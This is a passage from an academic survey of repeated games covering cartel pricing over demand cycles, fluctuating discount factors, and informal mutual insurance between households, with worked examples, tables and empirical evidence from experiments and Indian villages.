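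Mariuzzo and Walsh (2013), in *Commodity Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880–1886*, separated expected from unexpected demand. They used futures prices to infer what traders had expected grain to cost in New York, and treated the difference between the actual and expected price as the surprise. When grain cost one standard deviation more than expected, the probability of instability rose by about 3 percentage points in the short run and 15 in the long run. The number of weeks until the lakes reopened, or since they had opened, had no significant effect on stability. The railroads could foresee these seasonal swings, so if predictable high demand had destabilized the cartel, the effect should have appeared here. The same swings did affect markups, so the cartel seems to have adjusted its prices to demand without collapsing.

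The railroads may not have been in equilibrium. In Ellison's estimates, the triggers were too weak to deter cheating, because a railroad that cut its rates would have gained far more from the extra traffic than it lost from the slightly higher risk of a price war. Either Fink retaliated too rarely, or he responded to signals that the data capture poorly. It is hard to tell which from only about ten price wars.

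### Do margins fall in booms?

A broader test uses price-cost margins, the gap between price and cost as a share of price. If oligopolies have to keep prices down in booms, their margins should fall then relative to those of other industries.

Rotemberg and Saloner compared 20 US industries using annual data for 1947 to 1978. They used the hourly wage divided by the industry's output price as a rough inverse measure of the margin, and checked whether it rose when employment was above trend. It did in seven of the ten more concentrated industries and in three of the ten less concentrated ones. By an exact test, the probability of a gap at least this large arising by chance is about 9%.

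Studies disagree on whether margins rise or fall in booms. In their review, Spiegel and Stahl cite studies by Ian Domowitz, Glenn Hubbard and Bruce Petersen, who found that margins in concentrated US industries rise in booms, while those in unconcentrated industries tend to fall. This is the opposite of what Rotemberg and Saloner expected. A study of 14 industrial countries supported their view, finding that margins fall in booms, especially in concentrated industries. In 2013 Christopher Nekarda and Valerie Ramey revisited the methods behind several of the supportive findings with newer data and concluded that margins rise or stay the same when demand drives the boom.

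Even if margins fell in booms, that would not prove that cartels were restraining themselves. Customers may shop around more in busy periods, and firms short of cash may raise prices in slumps at the expense of future market share. Such causes are easier to isolate in a laboratory, where the experimenter sets costs and demand. *What Collusion?* (Wilson, 1998) links lower markups in booms to unilateral market power, a firm's ability to profit from a higher price without any understanding with its rivals. If such market power is enough to produce the pattern, margins that fall in booms reveal little about how patient the firms are.

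## A cartel when demand is persistent or the interest rate moves

Rotemberg and Saloner assumed that firms learn nothing about tomorrow's demand from today's. In most markets today's demand helps firms predict tomorrow's, because booms usually last more than one period and seasonal swings follow a known schedule. Undercutting is still most profitable when demand is high, but the future profit that a price war would destroy also depends on the current state. Whether persistence helps or hurts a cartel depends on how the gain from undercutting and the loss from a price war move together.

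### The same persistence, opposite effects

The duopoly of the previous section could earn a joint monopoly profit of 3 in a boom and 1 in a slump, with both states equally common. Let ρ be the autocorrelation of the state, so that each state continues into the next period with probability (1 + ρ)/2, which is 0.75 when ρ = 0.5 and 0.25 when ρ = −0.5. Expected industry profit k periods later is 2 + ρᵏ after a boom and 2 − ρᵏ after a slump.

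In a boom, each firm would gain half of the industry's profit by undercutting and would lose half of all future profit. The halves cancel, and full collusion requires

3 ≤ 2δ/(1 − δ) + ρδ/(1 − ρδ).

Persistence adds the last term. For ρ = 0.5, the condition rearranges to 3δ² − 7δ + 3 ≤ 0, and the threshold falls from 0.6 to about 0.566. For ρ = −0.5, it rearranges to δ² + δ ≥ 1, and the threshold rises to about 0.618. In both cases, the condition for slumps is easier to meet.

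In the donation game with a varying cost, persistence has the opposite effect. Players are most tempted to withhold when the cost is 3, which is also when mutual giving is worth least, 1 instead of 3. If high costs persist, a player in a costly period expects more such periods to follow, and so has less to lose by withholding. The last term changes sign, and ρ = 0.5 raises the threshold from 0.6 to about 0.634.

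| Autocorrelation of the state | δ* in the duopoly | δ* in the donation game |
|---|---|---|
| −1 (strict alternation) | 0.629 | 0.569 |
| −0.5 | 0.618 | 0.581 |
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 0.5 | 0.566 | 0.634 |
| 0.9 | 0.516 | 0.702 |

The two games have the same threshold when states are independent because their greatest temptation, relative to the average loss, is the same. When states persist, the most tempting state tends to be followed by high payoffs in one game, which makes cooperation easier to sustain, and by low payoffs in the other, which makes it harder.

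Persistence also affects how much a less patient cartel can earn. At δ = 0.55 and ρ = 0.5, the firms can sustain a boom profit of 2.12, and their average profit is 78% of the monopoly level. These figures fall to 1.57 and 64% if demand is independent, and to 1.45 and 61% if ρ = −0.5.

Persistence cannot help firms that are too impatient for any collusion. Let R_max be the highest industry profit that N firms ever reach in an equilibrium. Future profits never exceed R_max, so deterring cheating when profit is R_max requires (N − 1)R_max ≤ δR_max/(1 − δ), which means δ ≥ 1 − 1/N. Persistence therefore changes the discount factor needed for full collusion but not the minimum needed for partial collusion.

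### When demand follows a known cycle

In *The Impact of Cyclical Demand Movements on Collusive Behavior*, Haltiwanger and Harrington (1991) assume that demand rises to a peak and falls again on a fixed schedule, which firms know in advance. In this literature, a boom usually means that demand is growing and a recession that it is shrinking, whatever its level. They find that the gain from cheating is greatest in booms, but firms have the most difficulty colluding in recessions, because a price war then costs them relatively little. At the same level of demand, the price is therefore lower when demand is falling than when it is rising.

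*Tacit Collusion in the Presence of Cyclical Demand and Endogenous Capacity Levels* (Knittel and Lepore, 2006) uses a repeating eight-period demand cycle in numerical examples. Buyers take θ − 400p units at price p, and θ runs through 100, 125, 150, 175, 200, 175, 150 and 125. Suppose that two firms produce at no cost and without capacity limits, and that they charge the monopoly price in all other periods. They can then also charge it at the peak if δ is at least 0.631. When θ is 175, they need δ ≥ 0.483 if demand is rising and δ ≥ 0.616 if it is falling. The temptation to undercut is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the demand that follows.

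Collusion is never hardest to sustain just before demand rises. Suppose next period's monopoly profit, Π′, exceeds today's, Π, and the firms can just resist cheating next period. Then the profits after next period, discounted to next period, must be worth at least (N − 1)Π′ to the industry. Adding next period's profit and discounting to today gives at least δNΠ′. Since δ is at least 1 − 1/N, this is at least (N − 1)Π′, which is more than the (N − 1)Π needed to deter cheating today. Collusion is therefore hardest to sustain at the peak or while demand is falling.

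Whether the peak or the period after it binds depends on the shape of the cycle. In the eight-period example the peak binds, so the threshold for full collusion is 0.631. If θ were 195 rather than 175 in the period after the peak, that period would bind instead, with a threshold of about 0.66, because demand would still be near its highest and would only decline from there.

At δ = 0.6 the two firms can charge the monopoly price in six of the eight periods. Their price rises from 0.125 to 0.219 as demand grows, then drops to 0.154 at the peak, where a monopolist would charge 0.25. In the next period it is 0.160, compared with 0.219 at the same level of demand on the way up. It then rises to 0.188 while demand continues to fall. This fits Haltiwanger and Harrington's simulations, in which prices move against demand more often in recessions than in booms.

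### Random shocks and random growth

Few firms can predict when the next downturn will come. Kandori (1991), in *Correlated Demand Shocks and Price Wars During Booms*, kept demand random but let shocks persist. He found that the cartel's price still moves in the opposite direction to demand, as in Rotemberg and Saloner's model, if the discount factor and the number of firms satisfy a certain relationship.

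The incentive condition suggests two situations in which this happens. The first is when δ is exactly 1 − 1/N. The condition at R_max then leaves no slack, so industry profit has to be equally high in every state that can follow. However persistent demand is, the firms must hold profit constant over the cycle by cutting the price as demand grows. The second is when the market has many, very patient firms, because most of the future they care about lies beyond the current boom. Knittel and Lepore explain Kandori's result by noting that the distribution of demand approaches the same long-run pattern whatever the state is today. In the market with profits of 3 and 1, but with 20 firms instead of two, an autocorrelation of 0.5 lowers the threshold only from 0.9661 to 0.9656. In both situations, the cartel is still hardest to sustain when demand is high.

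*Collusion Over the Business Cycle* (Bagwell and Staiger, 1997) models a market in which demand grows at a random rate, alternating between fast and slow phases. Doubling the size of the market doubles both the gain from cheating and all the profits that follow, so the cartel's ability to collude depends on expected growth and not on market size. If growth rates are positively correlated over time, a slow phase makes further slow growth more likely, which lowers expected future profit relative to today's. Collusion is then hardest to sustain in slow phases, and the most collusive prices are weakly procyclical (at least as high in fast phases as in slow ones). If growth rates are negatively correlated, collusion is hardest to sustain in fast phases, and the most collusive prices are weakly countercyclical.

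Suppose monopoly profit grows by 10% per period in fast phases and shrinks by 10% in slow ones, and each phase continues with probability 0.8. Two firms then need δ ≥ 0.520 to charge the monopoly price in a slow phase, but only δ ≥ 0.478 in a fast one. If each phase instead continues with probability 0.2, the fast phase has the stricter requirement, δ ≥ 0.513.

Bagwell and Staiger also find that collusive prices swing more widely when booms are expected to be shorter and recessions longer. Both changes reduce the expected future profit of a firm in a recession. The 1995 working-paper version of *Collusion over the Business Cycle* also generalises Rotemberg and Saloner's model and interprets their price cuts as a response to transitory shocks. The two theories are then less opposed than they look, because a one-off surge in orders makes cheating attractive without raising later profits, whereas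 the start of a long expansion raises the profits that a firm would lose in later years by cheating.

### Capacity chosen in advance

The cartels above can threaten to wipe out all profit because each firm could serve the whole market. Knittel and Lepore study two firms that pay for capacity once, before a known demand cycle begins. Small capacities reduce the temptation to undercut, as in the previous section's capacity example. But they also make a price war a weaker punishment, because firms short of capacity do not drive the price down to cost.

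Suppose demand is θ − p and each firm can produce at most 2 units. The gain from undercutting the monopoly price and the loss from one period of price war both rise with demand up to θ = 4, where the gain is 2 and the loss is 1. Both then fall to zero at θ = 8, where the firms sell everything they can produce at the same price whether or not they collude.

The threat of a price war in a high-demand period can therefore be a weak deterrent. If capacity is expensive, firms build little of it. Just before the peak, a price war in the coming period would hardly hurt them, while just after it they face weaker demand, where a price war would hurt more. Prices are then lower when demand is rising than when it is at the same level but falling, the reverse of what Haltiwanger and Harrington found. If capacity is cheap, firms hold excess capacity to make the threatened price war severe, and Haltiwanger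 and Harrington's pattern returns.

At intermediate costs there is no single pattern. With the eight-period cycle and δ = 0.68, the firms charge less when demand is rising than when it is falling at the higher levels of demand, but more when θ is 125. *Collusion with Capacity Constraints over the Business Cycle* (Fabra, 2006) had already shown that, when firms cannot choose their capacities, small capacities can overturn Haltiwanger and Harrington's prediction, but the prediction survives if capacities are large enough.

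The cost of capacity also changes the patience required. In Knittel and Lepore's examples, monopoly pricing throughout the cycle requires a δ of about 0.64 when capacity is cheapest, close to the 0.631 calculated above for unlimited capacity, and about 0.94 when capacity is extremely expensive. In one high-cost example, with δ = 0.8, the firms compete openly in the lowest-demand period of every cycle. Each picks a price at random between 0.056 and 0.075, so one firm almost certainly undercuts the other once per cycle, as both expect. This does not happen at δ = 0.78 or 0.76, because the less patient firms choose larger capacities.

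### Tests that separate current from expected demand

Tests of whether margins fall in booms, like those in the previous section, mix the effects of current demand and expected future demand, because high demand today often means high demand tomorrow. The theories of persistent demand suggest a sharper test, which is whether margins are higher when firms expect collusion to become more profitable, holding current demand and cost constant.

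Borenstein and Shepard (1993), in *Dynamic Pricing in Retail Gasoline Markets*, did this for petrol stations, using sales volumes and retail and wholesale prices in 59 American cities over 72 months. With current demand and wholesale price held constant, retail margins were about 3.7% larger when stations expected demand to be 10% higher next month (an elasticity of about 0.37), and about 3.7% smaller when they expected the wholesale price to be 10% higher (an elasticity of about −0.37). The second effect makes sense if higher wholesale prices reduce the future profit from collusion. The version published in 1996 uses 43 cities and finds effects in the same directions.

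Two other explanations fit these results poorly. If stations were managing their stocks, an expected rise in the wholesale price should make the petrol in their tanks more valuable and raise today's margin, but margins fell. Borenstein and Shepard reject this explanation. Competition for loyal customers would also move margins in the opposite direction. As *Cyclical Markups* explains, a firm that has to attract customers now to profit from them later will raise its price when it expects slow sales growth, because new customers are then worth less. A firm in a cartel will instead have to charge less, because it has less to lose from a price war.

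The estimates give little information about how patient the stations are, because margins should respond to expected demand at any discount factor for which the incentive condition binds in some periods. The size of the response depends on the number of rivals and how quickly they notice a price cut. Rosenbaum and Yang, in *The Effects Of The Business Cycle On Oligopoly Coordination*, test the same prediction for US aluminium with several lag structures.

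Knittel and Lepore warn that the test can miss collusion. When capacity is expensive, a cartel may charge less before the peak than after it, and a researcher who looked only for Haltiwanger and Harrington's pattern would conclude that the firms were competing. Knittel and Lepore suggest looking at periods around changes in the cost of capacity, when the pattern should reverse.

### When the discount factor is the state

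The changing state can be the firms' discount factor instead of demand, with the temptation g and the loss per period ℓ held constant. Firms discount future profits more heavily when interest rates are high or when their product is more likely to become obsolete.

Let δₜ be the discount factor between periods t and t + 1. Players see it before they act, and each period's value is independent of earlier ones, with average δ̄. A loss in the next period has weight δₜ today. A loss two periods ahead has weight δₜδₜ₊₁, and since nobody yet knows δₜ₊₁, its expected weight is δₜδ̄. Losses further ahead have expected weights δₜδ̄², δₜδ̄³ and so on. The sum is δₜ/(1 − δ̄), so deviating never pays if

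δ_min/(1 − δ̄) ≥ g/ℓ,

where δ_min is the lowest discount factor that can occur. Current patience enters through its worst value and future patience through its average.

Suppose g and ℓ are both 1, so that a constant discount factor would need to be at least 0.5. If δₜ is 0.8 or 0.4 with equal probability, its average is 0.6 and the left-hand side is 0.4/0.4 = 1. Full cooperation is just sustainable, even though the discount factor is sometimes below 0.5. If δₜ is instead 0.9 or 0.3, the average is still 0.6, but the left-hand side falls to 0.3/0.4 = 0.75 and full cooperation fails. Players can still cooperate in the patient periods alone. Since these are half of all periods, the expected future losses from deviating, measured from the start of the next period, satisfy U = 0.5 + 0.6U, which gives U = 1.25. In a patient period, these losses have a present value of 0.9 × 1.25 = 1.125, which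 exceeds the temptation of 1.

*Tacit collusion under interest rate fluctuations* (Dal Bó, 2007) finds the highest profits a cartel can sustain under these conditions when it can choose any price. With N firms, g/ℓ at the monopoly price is N − 1. Some collusion is possible if the average discount factor is at least 1 − 1/N, and full collusion is possible if the lowest discount factor also satisfies the condition above. If only the first requirement is met, the firms earn the monopoly profit when δₜ exceeds a cutoff and a profit proportional to δₜ below it. For two firms and equally likely draws of 0.9 and 0.3, the cutoff is 0.5. The firms earn the full monopoly profit when the draw is 0.9 and 60% of it when the draw is 0.3, so they average 80%. With a constant discount factor of 0.6, the average of the two draws, they would earn 100%.

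Interest-rate volatility lowers a cartel's average profit because profit stops rising once the price reaches the monopoly level, so periods when firms are unusually patient cannot make up for periods when they are impatient. Lower average profit makes a price war a weaker threat, which lowers the sustainable price further. This happens even though Dal Bó's firms are risk-neutral, and insurance against interest-rate changes would not prevent it.

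At ordinary interest rates, volatility has little effect. Suppose firms need a year to detect a price cut and the interest rate is 2% or 10% with equal probability each year, giving discount factors of about 0.98 and 0.91. Up to 17 firms can then sustain the monopoly price, compared with 18 if the discount factor always equalled its average. The level of the rate matters more, since the limit would be 11 firms if the rate stayed at 10%.

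Real interest rates are also persistent, which the formula does not account for. Dal Bó argues that persistence matters less here than with demand, since a high discount factor helps collusion both today and tomorrow. Persistence still raises the threshold in the example with g = ℓ = 1 and a high draw of 0.8, where the low draw must be at least 0.4 if draws are independent and at least 0.421 if their autocorrelation is 0.5. Impatient players who expect to remain impatient have less to lose, like donors who expect costs to stay high. Dal Bó notes that his results need not hold for more general patterns of change and cites an example in his 2002 working paper, which also covers firms that compete in quantities.

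The timing of information matters here, as it did for costs in the donation game. If players must act before they learn δₜ, the condition becomes δ̄/(1 − δ̄) ≥ g/ℓ, and draws of 0.9 and 0.3 support cooperation in every period. According to Barlo and Ürgün's *Stochastic Discounting in Repeated Games* (2011), Michael Baye and Dennis Jansen reached a similar conclusion for repeated games in general in 1996. When players act before they see the discount factor, a folk theorem holds, meaning that sufficiently patient players can sustain any average payoffs that give each player more than the lowest payoff the others could force on them. When players see the discount factor first, they cannot sustain payoffs on the outer edge of that range.

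### Are long breakdowns inevitable?

Barlo and Ürgün let the discount factor depend on its own past. They conclude that in every subgame-perfect equilibrium, however patient the players are at the start, they will almost surely play the one-shot equilibrium for any chosen number of periods in a row, beginning at some finite date. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, both players would almost surely defect for a thousand periods in a row at some point.

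When the discount factor is close enough to zero, no future reward or punishment can outweigh a gain today, so players must play a one-shot equilibrium. At some point, the discount factor is also bound to fall so low that even a thousand favourable changes in a row could not bring it back above the critical level in time.

The second step assumes that the next discount factor depends only on the current one and that upward jumps are limited in size. It also assumes that values arbitrarily close to zero are always reachable and that the process keeps returning to a rich set of values. Finally, it assumes that the discount factor is a martingale, meaning that its expected value next period equals its current value.

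The martingale assumption undermines the conclusion. A martingale confined between 0 and 1 eventually settles down, so it cannot keep returning to different values. It may also never become small. Suppose it starts at δ₀, and let q be the probability that it ever falls to x or below. Because its expected value stays at δ₀ and it can never exceed 1, δ₀ ≤ qx + (1 − q), which gives

q ≤ (1 − δ₀)/(1 − x).

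Starting from 0.9, the chance of ever falling to 0.2 is at most 12.5%.

Barlo and Ürgün's own example shows the problem. An urn contains good and bad balls, and the discount factor is the share of good ones. In each period someone draws a ball at random and returns it with another of the same kind. If the urn starts with nine good balls and one bad one, the share usually stays high and changes less and less as balls are added. An earlier version of the paper bases the discount factor on a symmetric random walk instead. To be a martingale, the discount factor would then have to change by the same amount with every upward step, so it would eventually leave the range between 0 and 1.

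The bound does support the paper's other main result, a folk theorem for players who start out patient enough. If the discount factor starts at 0.99, it has at most a 2% chance of ever falling to 0.5, so the risk of a later breakdown barely lowers the initial value of cooperation.

Breakdowns of any length are inevitable if impatience keeps recurring, as it does when the discount factor is drawn independently each period. Suppose each draw has a 10% chance of being so low that only the one-shot equilibrium is possible. Three such draws in a row are certain to occur eventually, but the average wait is 1,110 periods.

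## Neighbours who insure each other against bad years

Changing conditions made cooperation harder in the cartel and the donation game, but they are the reason neighbours insure each other. A farmer with a good harvest helps one whose crop has failed, and expects the same in return in some later year. Usually no court would enforce the promise, so a farmer is tempted to keep everything whenever the harvest is good.

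Economists model this as a mutual-insurance game. In each period two players receive random incomes, which both can see, and each may then give some to the other. They cannot save. Both are risk-averse, meaning that an extra unit of consumption is worth more to them when they have little. If either player refuses an agreed transfer, the arrangement ends and both live on their own incomes for ever, which is known as autarky. This is the harshest threat available. As Kocherlakota (1993) points out in *Efficient Bilateral Risk Sharing without Commitment*, no equilibrium is worse for a player than autarky, because anyone can secure at least that much by giving nothing.

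Punishing a refusal with autarky also hurts the player who did nothing wrong, who might prefer to forgive. Ligon, Thomas and Worrall (2002), in *Informal Insurance Arrangements with Limited Commitment*, instead have the players switch to the efficient arrangement that is best for the wronged player and leaves the one who refused no better off than in autarky. This deters refusal just as strongly, and the wronged player has no reason to renegotiate.

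### Full insurance

Suppose first that total income is constant, so that one player's good year is the other's bad year. Under full insurance with equal shares, both always consume the average income, ȳ. A player with income y who shares it gives up u(y) − u(ȳ) in utility today. This is greatest when the player has the highest possible income and the other therefore has the lowest. If incomes are independent over time, the lucky player facing the unlucky one is therefore in the binding state. With y_H for the highest income and E u(y) for average utility in autarky, the formula for independent states becomes

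δ* = [u(y_H) − u(ȳ)] / [u(y_H) − E u(y)].

*Riskiness, Risk Aversion, and Risk Sharing* (Laczó 2008) derives this threshold and shows that equal shares require the least patience. If the shares were unequal, the player with the smaller share would gain more by refusing and lose less afterwards.

For example, let a fair coin decide each period which player gets 3 and which gets 1, and let utility be the natural logarithm of consumption. The lucky player gains ln 3 − ln 2 = 0.405 by refusing to share. Insurance is worth ln 2 − ½(ln 3 + ln 1) = 0.144 per period on average. The threshold is therefore 0.405/(0.405 + 0.144), or about 0.738.

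Greater risk makes full insurance easier to sustain. With incomes of 2.5 and 1.5 the threshold is 0.874, and with 3.5 and 0.5 it is 0.575. A wider gap increases the temptation to refuse, but it increases the value of insurance by more. Greater risk aversion also lowers the threshold. If utility is −1/c instead of ln c, where c is consumption, the threshold for incomes of 3 and 1 falls from 0.738 to 0.5. Laczó proves that more risk-averse players always need less patience when total income is constant, and that greater risk also reduces the patience needed, under some restrictions on how the risk increases.

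The effect of risk is less clear when both players can have a bad year at once. In one of Laczó's examples with independent incomes, a wider spread around the same mean raises the threshold from 0.32 to 0.35. The wider spread also makes total income more variable, which the players cannot insure each other against. When Laczó holds the variability of total income constant, the threshold falls to 0.26. The example depends on an unusual utility function with a sharp bend, so it shows that the effect can reverse but not that it often does.

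Variable total income can also change which state binds. Laczó assumes that the binding state is still the one in which the highest income meets the lowest. This is correct with logarithmic utility or with only two income levels, but it can fail otherwise. Suppose utility is −1/c and each player independently receives 1, 2 or 10. A player with 10 who shares equally with a player with 1 loses only 0.08 in utility, because utility changes little at high consumption. A player with 2 who does the same loses 0.17, so the binding state is the one in which a player with 2 has to help a player with 1.

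### Smaller transfers

Players too impatient for full insurance can agree on a smaller transfer. Suppose that in the coin-flip example the lucky player always gives τ. A player who is lucky today will also be lucky in half of all later periods, so in discounted terms good periods have a weight of 1 − δ/2 and bad ones a weight of δ/2. The lucky player is willing to give if

(1 − δ/2) ln(3 − τ) + (δ/2) ln(1 + τ) ≥ (1 − δ/2) ln 3.

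A very small transfer τ lowers a neighbour's utility by τ/3 when they give it in a good period and raises it by τ when they receive it in a bad one. The condition then becomes δ/2 ≥ (1 − δ/2)/3, or δ ≥ 0.5. Larger transfers also fail when δ is below 0.5, because each additional unit hurts the giver more and helps the receiver less.

| δ | Largest transfer | Consumption of lucky and unlucky player | Share of the utility gain from full insurance |
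|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 3.00 and 1.00 | 0% |
| 0.55 | 0.20 | 2.80 and 1.20 | 40% |
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 2.59 and 1.41 | 69% |
| 0.70 | 0.84 | 2.16 and 1.84 | 98% |
| 0.738 and above | 1.00 | 2.00 and 2.00 | 100% |

At δ = 0.6 the players can sustain only 41% of the full transfer, but this gives them 69% of the full benefit, because the first units go to someone who badly needs them. Unlike in the price-setting cartel, scaling down the transfer makes cooperation easier to sustain, because it reduces the temptation to withhold it by more than it reduces the value of the arrangement.

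### Transfers that depend on the past

The transfers in the table depend only on current incomes, as in a 1993 model by Stephen Coate and Martin Ravallion. A lucky player would give more today if that earned better treatment afterwards. Jonathan Thomas and Tim Worrall worked out the best arrangement of this kind for wages in 1988, in a model where a worker can quit for a better offer and an employer can replace the worker. Ligon and colleagues extended this solution to two risk-averse households.

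Each state has a range of ways to divide total income that both households would accept rather than leave. If last period's division lies within the current range, the households keep it. Otherwise they move to the nearest end of the range, where one of them is just willing to stay. The division is defined in general as the ratio of the households' marginal utilities, and with logarithmic utility as each household's share of total income.

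In an example from Ligon and colleagues, each household independently has a 10% chance of a bad year, in which its income halves, say from 20 to 10. Full insurance would require a transfer of 5 whenever only one household has a bad year. Laczó calculates that at δ = 0.94 and with logarithmic utility, the lucky household gives 4.53. It then keeps a slightly larger share of total income, with the other household in effect repaying about 0.6 in every year when both do well and about 0.3 when both do badly. This continues until one household again has a bad year alone, when it receives 4.53 regardless of any earlier debt. If transfers could depend only on current incomes, the largest sustainable one would be about 2.2.

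This arrangement resembles the informal credit common in villages, where lenders keep no written records, take no collateral and accept late repayment in hard times. A poorer household may even have to repay a richer one. This can happen when a household helps its neighbour in a very good year, then has a middling year while the neighbour is still doing badly.

History-dependent transfers cannot lower the threshold for full insurance, which is 0.964 in this example, because under full insurance the division never changes. But they do lower the patience needed for any insurance at all. With transfers that depend only on current incomes, the minimum is about 0.917. To find the minimum with repayments, consider a very small gift, scaled so that it costs the giver 0.5 in utility and is worth 1 to the receiver. In every later year with equal incomes, which has probability 0.82, the receiver makes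 a repayment that costs ρ in utility and is worth ρ to the giver. Let C and D be the expected value of the arrangement, from next year on, to the creditor and the debtor. At the lowest possible δ, each household is only just willing to pay when its turn comes, so δC = 0.5 and δD = ρ. Years in which a household pays therefore add nothing to its expected value, which leaves

C = 0.82(ρ + 0.5) + 0.09(1 + ρ),

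D = 0.09(1 + ρ).

The solution is δ ≈ 0.867, with ρ ≈ 0.085. Ligon and colleagues give a slightly lower limit of 0.855.

In the coin-flip example, memory makes no lasting difference. Charness and Genicot (2008), in *Informal Risk Sharing in an Infinite-horizon Experiment*, note that with only two states, the best arrangement settles into a fixed transfer once each player has been lucky. Incomes are never equal, so there are no years when neither player needs help and past help can be repaid. The minimum patience needed for any insurance therefore remains 0.5.

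### Does insurance eventually become complete?

The main result of Kocherlakota's *Implications of Efficient Risk Sharing without Commitment* (1996) describes how efficient arrangements behave in the long run. An arrangement is efficient here if no other sustainable arrangement would make one player better off without harming the other. If the players are patient enough to sustain at least one first-best allocation, every efficient arrangement converges to a first-best one with probability one. Otherwise, consumption keeps fluctuating for ever, and its long-run distribution does not depend on how the players divided the gains at the start.

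At δ = 0.8 in the coin-flip example, players can sustain any constant division that gives each of them at least 3^(1 − δ/2), or 1.93, out of the total of 4. Suppose one player starts out consuming only 1.8. The player accepts this while unlucky, but would refuse to hand over 1.2 after a lucky draw. The efficient arrangement raises this player's consumption to 1.93 at the first lucky draw and keeps it there. From then on both players have full insurance, and the lack of enforcement no longer affects what they consume.

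At δ = 0.6, the players cannot sustain any constant division. Once each player has been lucky at least once, each consumes 2.59 in good periods and 1.41 in bad ones from then on. Their consumption never becomes smoother, because a lucky player always has the same reason to refuse a larger transfer.

The result depends on both players being free to leave. Kocherlakota shows that if one of them could make a binding promise, some first-best allocation would always be sustainable, because the allocation could give the other player a large enough share to stay. Efficient insurance would then become complete in the long run, however impatient the players were.

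### When incomes change places slowly

A player with a high income who expects to keep it gains less from insurance, so players must be more patient to sustain cooperation when incomes persist, as in the donation game. Suppose one player earns 3 and the other earns 1, and they swap incomes with probability m/2 each period. Mobility, m, is 0 when they never swap and 1 when a fair coin decides each period who earns 3.

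A player who is lucky today expects to be lucky for a discounted share w of the time, counting today, where

w = ½ + ½(1 − δ)/(1 − (1 − m)δ).

Autarky is worth w ln 3 per period to this player, and full insurance is worth ln 2. Insurance is therefore sustainable if w is at most ln 2/ln 3, or 0.631, which rearranges to

δ* = 0.738/(0.738 + 0.262m).

Lowering mobility (m) from 1 to 0.5 raises the threshold from 0.738 to about 0.85, and at m = 0.1 the threshold is about 0.97. With no mobility, the threshold reaches 1 because the richer player would never get anything back.

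In the income-sharing groups that Juan-Bartroli and Muñoz-Sobrado study, someone who withholds a contribution still receives an equal share of what the others pay into the pot, which makes cheating more attractive. In the two-player example with full pooling, a rich player who withholds consumes 3.5, instead of the 3 they would consume without that share. The threshold is then 0.80 with full mobility and 0.87 with half. The richer player determines the threshold because they gain 0.56 in utility by withholding, compared with 0.22 for the poorer player, and can expect less from the pot later if incomes persist.

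Juan-Bartroli and Muñoz-Sobrado describe a contribution norm with a single number, β. A member with a fraction w of the group's income should contribute a share w^β of their own income, so β = 0 means full pooling. They call norms with β between 0 and 1 regressive and norms with β above 1 progressive. These labels are misleading because the share members contribute rises with income for every β above 0.

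The table applies these norms to the example with full mobility.

| β | Rich player contributes | Poor player contributes | δ* | Share of the utility gain from full insurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 0.80 | 100% |
| 1 | 75% | 25% | 0.76 | 100% |
| 2 | 56% | 6% | 0.70 | 97% |
| 4 | 32% | 0.4% | 0.61 | 75% |
| 8 | 10% | almost 0% | 0.54 | 31% |

With two players, β = 1 also gives both the same consumption, but it requires less patience than full pooling because the poor player contributes less, which leaves less for a cheating rich player to take. The patience threshold keeps falling as β rises further, but mainly because everyone has to contribute less under the norm.

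Juan-Bartroli and Muñoz-Sobrado suggest that groups whose norms are easy to sustain will survive or be imitated, so the norm with the lowest threshold will prevail in the long run. In their numerical results for six members, the β with the lowest threshold first rises and then falls as inequality grows, and is lower when mobility is higher. In the two-player example, no norm has the lowest threshold, because a norm that demands less always has a lower one. A group that adopted a norm demanding very little would survive with hardly any insurance, so a theory of which norms survive would also need to count what members gain from them.

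To isolate the effect of inequality, Juan-Bartroli and Muñoz-Sobrado hold today's incomes constant and make future incomes more unequal. If β is 1 or less, greater future inequality lowers the threshold, because living without the pot becomes riskier. If β is above 1, the threshold may first rise and then fall, especially when mobility is low. In that case, greater inequality raises the share the richest member must contribute, and that member will probably stay the richest for some time.

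Juan-Bartroli and Muñoz-Sobrado also add a government that taxes income and redistributes the revenue, losing part of it in the process. Taxes reduce the need for private insurance, which can leave players less well insured overall. In the coin-flip example with two players who help each other directly, a tax that lost no revenue and halved the income gap would leave them with 2.5 and 1.5 before any private transfer. Without the tax, players with δ = 0.8 could insure each other fully and end up with 2 each. With it, the largest transfer they could sustain would be 0.2, so they would end up with 2.3 and 1.7. The tax makes autarky less bad, so players have less reason to keep helping each other, and it does not make up for the private help that disappears. In the model, a government that can count on private cooperation therefore sets the tax at the level where cooperation is only just sustainable.

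### Insurance in the laboratory

Charness and Genicot tested the coin-flip game with 94 subjects in Los Angeles. In each round, one randomly chosen member of each pair received 200 units on top of a fixed income, and both could then make transfers. A pair continued to the next round with a probability of 0.8 or 0.9. The experimenters paid each subject for one round, drawn at random at the end. If every round had counted, good and bad luck would have evened out over the session, and subjects would have had little risk to insure against.

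Subjects who received the 200 units gave away 23.7 on average when the continuation probability was 0.8 and 49.5 when it was 0.9. Full insurance would have required giving 100 when the fixed incomes were equal. Subjects who had taken fewer risks in an earlier investment task also gave more. Both patterns fit the theory and would not follow from simple generosity.

The thresholds help explain how much subjects gave. At the median risk aversion of the more cautious half, equal partners need a δ of about 0.78 to sustain any insurance and 0.90 to sustain full insurance. The theory therefore predicts that this half will transfer 12 units at 0.8 and 100 at 0.9, and the actual medians were 20 and 70. It predicts that the less cautious half will give nothing at 0.8 and 31 at 0.9, and they gave 15 and 20. Transfers responded less sharply to the continuation probability than the theory predicts. Some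 of the giving must have another explanation, because subjects who had not received the 200 units also gave 6 to 12 units on average. The predictions are also sensitive to how the experimenters measured risk aversion, because they treated the investment task as the subjects' only source of income.

Inequality reduced transfers, although theory predicts that it should increase them. In some pairs both members had a fixed income of 70, while in others one had 20 and the other 120. Lucky subjects gave 47.5 on average in the equal pairs and 34.2 in the unequal ones. Charness and Genicot suggest that equals find it easier to coordinate or to identify with each other. The result does not test the claims about inequality and mobility above, because the gap in fixed incomes lasted for the whole match and only the recipient of the 200 units changed.

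### Insurance in villages

Ligon and colleagues applied the theory to six years of data on 106 households in three villages in southern India. They found that the villagers had a great deal of insurance, but not full insurance. When a household's share of village income rose by one percentage point, its share of village consumption rose on average by 0.28 points in Aurepalle, 0.12 in Shirapur and 0.13 in Kanzara. It would not have risen at all with full insurance, and would have risen by a full point in autarky.

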